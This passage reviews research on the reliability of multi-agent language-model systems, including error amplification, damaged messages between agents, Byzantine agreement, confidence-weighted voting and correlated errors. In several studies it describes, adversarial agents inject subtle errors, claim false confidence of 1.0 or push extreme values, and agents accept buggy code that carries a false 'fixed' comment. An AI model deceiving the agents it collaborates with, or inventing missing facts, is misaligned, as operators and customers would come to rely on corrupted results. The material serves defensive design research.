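Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team type and test. They define two measures of error amplification. The *task-level* factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The *trace-level* factor is an estimate of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, which they derive from the text the agents produce during a run. Both 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors.

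| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failure rate compared with a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct exchange | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column follows from the average success rates. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. The factor could not be 17, because the single agents already failed 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

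The figure for independent agents also can't describe errors passing from one agent to another, because these agents exchange no messages. Each sends its result to a program that joins the results without comparing them, so a mistake can reach the final output unchecked. When Kim and colleagues sorted errors by type, they found no coordination failures in independent teams, which makes a high factor for work caused by such failures hard to interpret. In their statistical model of performance, the trace-level factor had no significant effect once they accounted for the other measures.

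*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites both figures alongside a theorem in which amplification means the whole system's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. If several agents work on separate parts of a task and any uncaught mistake spoils the whole, this ratio can't exceed the number of agents. With four agents that each fail 5% of the time, the whole fails 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), 3.7 times the rate for one agent. If a coordinator catches half of the mistakes, the ratio falls to 1.9. A ratio of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents, but the main experiments by Kim and colleagues used no more than four.

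Their breakdown by type of error is more relevant to partial messages. It includes *context omission*, in which an agent fails to use earlier information that the current step requires. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for agents that debated and 8.3% for agents with a central coordinator. No one damaged any messages in these experiments, so these are rates for normal operation. Letting workers under a central coordinator also communicate directly with each other raised coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, from 1.8% to 12.4%.

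## Which designs limit the damage

In Kim and colleagues' tests, agents with a central coordinator less often failed to use information they already had. A message fault removes or changes information before the agent gets it, so a remedy may also have to deliver the message, detect that the content is wrong, and obtain the right content. A remedy that does one of these may still fail at the next.

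Suppose a summariser drops the line about the seal from the report on order 4127. Resending the summary won't restore the line. A list of required facts lets the verifier detect that the line is missing, but doesn't show whether the seal was broken. The shop's log would show that, but the verifier will reread the log only if it has been alerted to the omission or if it does so for every order.

### A second route for the evidence

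In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the Flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of damaged runs, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical. In Flat, the worker's evidence reaches the decider both through the verifier and directly. The researchers damaged only the route through the verifier, so the decider still received an intact copy.

This helps only if the fault occurs after the routes divide. If the request never reaches the worker, there is no evidence to copy, and if the worker's lookup returns a wrong amount, both copies contain it. A comparison with faults at three points in the workflow shows the difference:

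| Fault | Difference in success rate, Flat compared with Sequential |
|---|---|
| Request lost | Within 0.5 points |
| Observation lost | Within 0.7 points |
| Observation corrupted | Within 0.3 points |
| Evidence lost | +66.5 points |
| Evidence corrupted | +42.3 points |

If these five faults were equally common, the average gain would be about 22 points. The gain in the main experiment was about 50 points because five of its six faults occurred at the evidence handoff. A system whose faults mostly occur before that handoff would gain much less from a second route.

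Across the 1,408 damaged cases, switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, while switching to Flat rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. The two changes rescued almost entirely different cases, so it may be worth making both. The choice of model also mattered more within Flat, where agents still had evidence to work with. Among tasks that the same agents had completed without a fault, Flat failed 36.8% with one model and 61.6% with another.

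The second copy did little to expose damage. Among runs with complete records, 94.6% failed in Sequential and 32.1% in Flat, but the share that failed silently was similar, at 17.6% and 16.6%. Silent failures therefore made up 51.6% of failures in Flat, compared with 18.6% in Sequential. Nearly all of them followed a partial or corrupted message.

A program could make better use of the two copies by comparing them field by field. If only one copy mentions the seal, the fuller copy is very likely the right one. If one has €84.50 and the other €48.50, the program can detect an error but needs a third copy or another look at the log to determine which amount is correct.

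### Two structures called "hierarchical"

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that when one agent made errors, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the Hierarchical design did as badly as the chain.

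The two studies use the same words for different arrangements:

| Name | Zhou and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential or linear | A chain from planner to decider | A one-way chain |
| Flat | The same chain plus a direct line from worker to decider | Agents that all talk to each other in both directions |
| Hierarchical | A supervisor that gets its evidence from one worker | A mixture of one-way and two-way communication |

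One of the hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested is MAD, in which two agents debate and a third judges. If one debater is wrong, the judge still has the other's answer. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of hierarchical systems to the top agent seeing several answers to the same problem. The supervisor in the other study had only one worker, so if that worker's message was lost, the supervisor had nothing to judge. Although MAD is classed as hierarchical, it has more in common with the other study's Flat design, since the final agent in both has a second source to fall back on.

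The two studies also introduced different faults. Zhou and colleagues damaged a message on one link, so an intact copy could still arrive by another. Huang and colleagues either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or changed a fifth of the lines or sentences in its output. Either way, the error was in the message before it was sent, so a second link from the same agent would have carried the same error, and recovery required an answer from a different agent.

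The three structures ranked in the same order with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and with both ways of introducing errors. The exact figures are less certain. The paper's conclusion lists losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems under the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.5%. Two of the six systems, neither of them hierarchical, ran only on programming, the task where errors did the most harm. This may have widened the gap between hierarchical systems and the others.

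In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) use software to search for a resilient topology, or arrangement of agents. They train one model to predict how well a system will withstand disturbances such as failed agents, then use reinforcement learning to train a second model to propose topologies that score well on this prediction. Their method then adapts each agent's instructions to its place in the network. They report substantial gains that carry over to new tasks and models. A topology chosen for one kind of disturbance may still suit another badly, as the two meanings of "hierarchical" illustrate.

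### Agents that challenge or correct messages

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the two weaker structures. Their *Challenger* method adds a passage to every agent's instructions that allows it to question the messages it receives. Their *Inspector* is an extra agent that intercepts all messages, checks them for errors and corrects them. (AgentAsk also inspects messages, but it asks an agent about a problem instead of rewriting the text.)

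They tested both on Self-collaboration, a chain of an analyst, a coder and a tester. These are its scores on short programming problems:

| Condition | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors introduced | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| One agent instructed to make errors | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into one agent's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

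Together, the Challenger and the Inspector recovered 96.4% of the loss when an agent had instructions to make errors, and about 93% when the researchers inserted errors into messages. They did no noticeable harm when there were no errors. The Challenger adds no agent to the team, while the Inspector needs at least one extra model call for every message.

These remedies worked on problems where the task description contains everything needed for a correct answer. An Inspector that finds a faulty line of code can write a better one, since all the agents run on the same model and can do much of each other's work. But if the refund report has lost the line about whether the customer broke a seal, an Inspector can't work out the missing fact, however capable it is. It can at best flag the gap, and if it has been instructed to correct messages, it might fill the gap with a guess.

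Obvious errors were also easier to catch. Most systems coped better with broken syntax than with code that ran but did the wrong thing. An obvious error could even help fix another one. In one case, the researchers inserted an obvious error into a program that already contained a mistake. Another agent pointed out the inserted error, and the coder corrected both.

All six systems could be misled into accepting a faulty line of code when it carried a comment that the bug had been corrected. In the example that Huang and colleagues describe, the agents found the error when the comment was absent. An agent checking a message can therefore do worse if it sees the sender's assurance along with the evidence than if it sees only the evidence.

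### Resending, checking and rereading

In a further study of 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues separated remedies for delivery problems from remedies for content problems. *Execution-side protection* resends messages that don't arrive and suppresses duplicates. *Evidence protection* checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't.

| Fault | Success without protection | Remedy that helped | Success with it |
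|---|---|---|---|
| Lost message | 0% | Execution-side | 100% |
| Duplicate message | 0% | Execution-side | 100% |
| Partial message | 55.6% | Evidence | 100% |
| Corrupted identity | 50.0% | Evidence | 100% |
| Out-of-date message | 100% | None needed | 100% |

Of the 106 runs that failed without protection, execution-side protection rescued 67.9% and evidence protection rescued the other 32.1%. The two never rescued the same run, which makes sense because resending a message doesn't correct a report that arrived damaged, and an evidence check can't examine a report that hasn't arrived.

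The split depends on which faults were tested, so it doesn't show that delivery problems matter twice as much as content problems. The success rates are consistent with 36 runs for each fault. If that is the number, all 72 runs with lost or duplicate messages failed, as did 34 of the 72 with partial messages or corrupted identities. In the main experiment, partial messages were the main source of silent failures, so a developer who installed only execution-side protection would leave the least visible problems unaddressed.

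In a targeted test of evidence protection, every damaged run in Flat succeeded without protection because the second copy was intact. But in 97.2% of these runs, an agent along the way had accepted bad evidence. Evidence protection removed all of these false acceptances without changing the success rate. A developer who looked only at final results would therefore have seen no benefit and would have missed that the verifier was approving reports it should have rejected.

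On a set of forum tasks, evidence protection raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% with partial messages and from 33.3% to 77.8% with corrupted ones. Agents also scored 77.8% in runs without faults, so the protection restored success to the normal rate but did not fix the agents' ordinary mistakes. The software fetched fresh evidence in every damaged run, and the agents used it in 88.9% of them.

Refetching evidence takes time, so Zhou and colleagues compared two policies. One rereads the source in every run, and the other, *guarded read-back*, rereads it only after a check fails. In undamaged runs, guarded read-back made two fewer web requests, or 15.4% of the total in Sequential and 13.3% in Flat. It used the same number of model calls and completed as many tasks.

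This saving depends on a check that detects the damage. The study's checks used a definition of the evidence each task required, and they triggered a reread whenever the tested faults made one necessary. In the refund case, a similar check would detect a missing seal but would probably accept a wrong amount without rereading the log. Rereading the log every time would catch both, which may well justify two extra requests for large refunds.

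### When the fault reaches every route

All of these successes required an undamaged source of information. To find the limit, Zhou and colleagues let the same corruption affect more and more of the system, with 18 runs in each condition:

| What the corruption affects | Sequential, successes without and with protection | Flat, successes without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence handoff | 0 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
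| Handoff and later recovery messages | 0 and 0 | 18 and 18 |
| Every route for the evidence | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In Sequential, protection rescued all 18 runs when only the first handoff was corrupted and none when the fault also affected the recovery messages. Flat lasted longer because its direct line still worked, but it failed completely once the fault reached that line too. The agents' actions on the website had succeeded in all these conditions, but the system lacked trustworthy evidence of them.

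Accidental faults can easily recur when a message is resent. A noisy connection may damage one message and leave the next alone, but a length limit cuts every long report at about the same point, and a summariser that drops the seal as a minor detail will probably drop it again on the second attempt. A test that damages only one message may make resending look like a complete fix, even though it would do nothing against a recurring fault. The recovery route therefore has to avoid the component that caused the damage. For instance, the verifier could query the log directly instead of asking for a new summary.

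### Agreement when some members are faulty

Some designs make several agents agree on one version before any of them acts. *Byzantine fault tolerance* is the ability of a group to reach agreement even when some members send arbitrary messages, including different messages to different recipients. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals camped around a city. The messengers are reliable but some of the generals are traitors who lie, whereas in the two generals puzzle both generals are honest but a messenger might not get through.

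A group of three agents can't reliably agree on an instruction if one of them is faulty. Suppose a coordinator tells a payment agent and a parcel agent whether to refund a customer or send a replacement, and the two agents then tell each other what they heard. The payment agent hears "refund" from the coordinator, but the parcel agent reports hearing "replace". Either the coordinator sent two different instructions or the parcel agent is misreporting, and the payment agent can't tell which.

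If the coordinator is working correctly, the payment agent must obey it and pay. But if the coordinator sent both instructions, the same reasoning leads the parcel agent to send a replacement, and the customer gets both the payment and the replacement.

Adding a third agent below the coordinator solves the problem. If the coordinator sends "refund" to two agents and "replace" to one, and all three accurately report what they received, each gets two votes for a refund and one for a replacement, so they agree. If the coordinator works correctly and one agent misreports, the other two still have a majority for the right instruction.

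In general, Lamport and colleagues proved that agreement is possible with plain messages if and only if more than two thirds of the members are loyal. A group of *N* members with *B* faulty ones therefore needs

*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1

which means 4 members to tolerate one fault, 7 for two and 10 for three. If members can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, the group can cope with any number of traitors, because no member can misquote another without detection.

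*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) explains that the bound for plain messages assumes that all agents run in sync, that each can reach every other, and that the links are reliable. Message faults violate the last assumption. A designer can still apply the bound by counting the sender of a damaged message as faulty, since the recipients can't tell a garbled instruction from a malicious one. Each bad link may then reduce the number of other faulty agents the group can tolerate.

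The theorem shows that a suitable procedure exists, but agents that simply discuss the matter aren't following one. It also covers only agreement, so four agents that faithfully exchange a report missing its line about the seal will agree on an incomplete report.

### Language models trying to agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents reach agreement just by talking. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. The run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop.

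Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. Qwen3 14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and Qwen3 8B in 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Groups that failed mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number, so the failure was at least visible. Adding a single disruptive agent to eight honest ones made the success rate collapse.

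In this study, the success rate of Qwen3 14B fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that some agents might be malicious, though none were. In Becker and colleagues' debates, a warning about unreliable information did no measurable harm when the information was true. Suspicion may do more harm in a task where only agreement counts.

Anand and Pappas combined language models with a classical procedure. They gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B and added disruptive agents that pushed towards very high or very low numbers. The classical bound implies that agreement should be possible with up to seven disruptive agents, but the agents often failed to reach it with far fewer. Giving them more rounds didn't reliably help.

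The researchers then filtered the numbers before the agents saw them. To handle up to *B* faulty agents, software discards the *B* lowest and *B* highest proposals. With this filter, the groups agreed in nearly 100% of runs. Even when the filter was set for six faulty agents and there were none, it raised agreement from 60% to 100%, in ten trials with the filter and ten without. The filter may therefore work partly by giving a weak model fewer numbers to consider.

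The disruptive agents in this test gave extreme values, which the filter removes, but Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer opponent could stay within the honest range. A filter may work better against accidental errors, since they aren't designed to evade it. If three agents read the shop's log separately and report €84.50, €84.50 and €48.50, discarding the lowest and highest leaves the right amount. Like a vote, the filter fails if all three copied the amount from one corrupted report. It also needs values that software can sort, so it can't handle "seal broken" or a plan written in prose.

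### Trusting the more confident agent

When software can't sort the answers, some designs weight each agent by how reliable it seems. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a system works with six faulty agents out of seven, where the classical limit is two. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and adopts the answer of any connected agent that is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

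However, the six "faulty" agents were only weaker models. In one set-up, they ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the sound agent ran on GPT-4o mini, and all seven tried to answer correctly. Across the seven, 59% to 70% of first answers to the mathematics questions were right, so the weaker agents must have been right more than half the time even if the stronger one was always right. The classical bound allows for faulty members that behave arbitrarily, so this result doesn't break it.

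The test was also small, with ten questions per subject, chosen because the strong model did well on them and the weak one did badly. Groups that used the models' stated confidence got 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions right but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions. Zheng and colleagues got better results by training a classifier to judge each answer from the model's internal state. Groups using the classifier chose the right answer every time, even though only one agent in seven had it at first. This suggests that the models' internal states contain a useful signal, but only developers with access to those states can use it.

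Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the same voting method with faulty agents that gave wrong answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. In one experiment, four agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of 2026, solved every problem in a contest mathematics set on their own. After they exchanged answers with three faulty agents, the group got 10% of the problems right.

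Lee and colleagues propose an alternative in which the receiver ignores the sender's confidence and scores each message itself. It discards up to a set number of the messages that score below its own answer, then revises its answer using the rest. With this method, the same group got 93.3% of the problems right rather than 10%, but each of the four strong agents had done slightly better before hearing from the others.

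If the network has enough connections and each agent has no more unreliable neighbours than expected, the method formally guarantees that every message that survives the filter scores at least as high as the worst-scored message from a reliable agent. However, the receiver assigns these scores and may get them wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent with a wrong answer can discard its neighbours' correct answers and stay wrong. Seven agents also need 91 model calls to exchange answers for six rounds, compared with seven calls if each answers once.

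False confidence can also arise by accident, as when a summary drops "presumably" from a guess. Having the receiver score claims guards against this only if the receiver can judge them, as a strong model can with a mathematics problem. A verifier that can't see the log has no basis for scoring "unopened" lower than "opened".

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system that has several evaluators score each answer and combines their scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A few absurd scores can't move this point far, and the method works as long as most evaluators are honest. The system has no leader, so the group doesn't have to start again when one turns out to be faulty.

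### Whether agents fail independently

Voting removes errors best when the voters make them independently, and several designs rely on this. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that errors are independent across runs of a model with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random word choices. It also analyses what happens when this assumption is relaxed. If each run is independently wrong 5% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. Changing the seed doesn't protect against mistakes that come from the model's training or the text in its context, because both stay the same.

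*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If *N* agents are each right with probability *p*, and ρ is the average correlation between them, the variance of the share that is right is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0, this shrinks towards zero as the group grows. With any fixed positive ρ, it never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. By this measure, *N* correlated agents are worth only *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent ones:

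| Agents | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes, and more so if they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Agents that run on the same model have the same developer and architecture, so their errors are probably even more correlated.

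In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which model was right.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) studied a problem closer to damaged messages. Three different models used retrieved evidence to decide how real events had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent. Combining them added only 1.01 percentage points. When the models failed together, the cause was typically ambiguous, incomplete or misleading evidence.

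A group can still adjust how many votes it requires. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models on four tasks to estimate how their errors coincide, then predicted the losses on held-out cases. The best threshold depends on these correlations and on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. If wrongly paying a refund costs the shop much more than wrongly refusing one, the shop may want to require more than a bare majority before paying. In the study's model, correlated errors leave some risk that adding more agents cannot remove.

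Adding a different model to the group may help if the others have misread an intact report on order 4127, but it can't supply a line that none of them received. At least one agent needs to read the log itself to recover that line. If the warehouse may have entered the wrong parcel in the log, someone has to look at the parcel.
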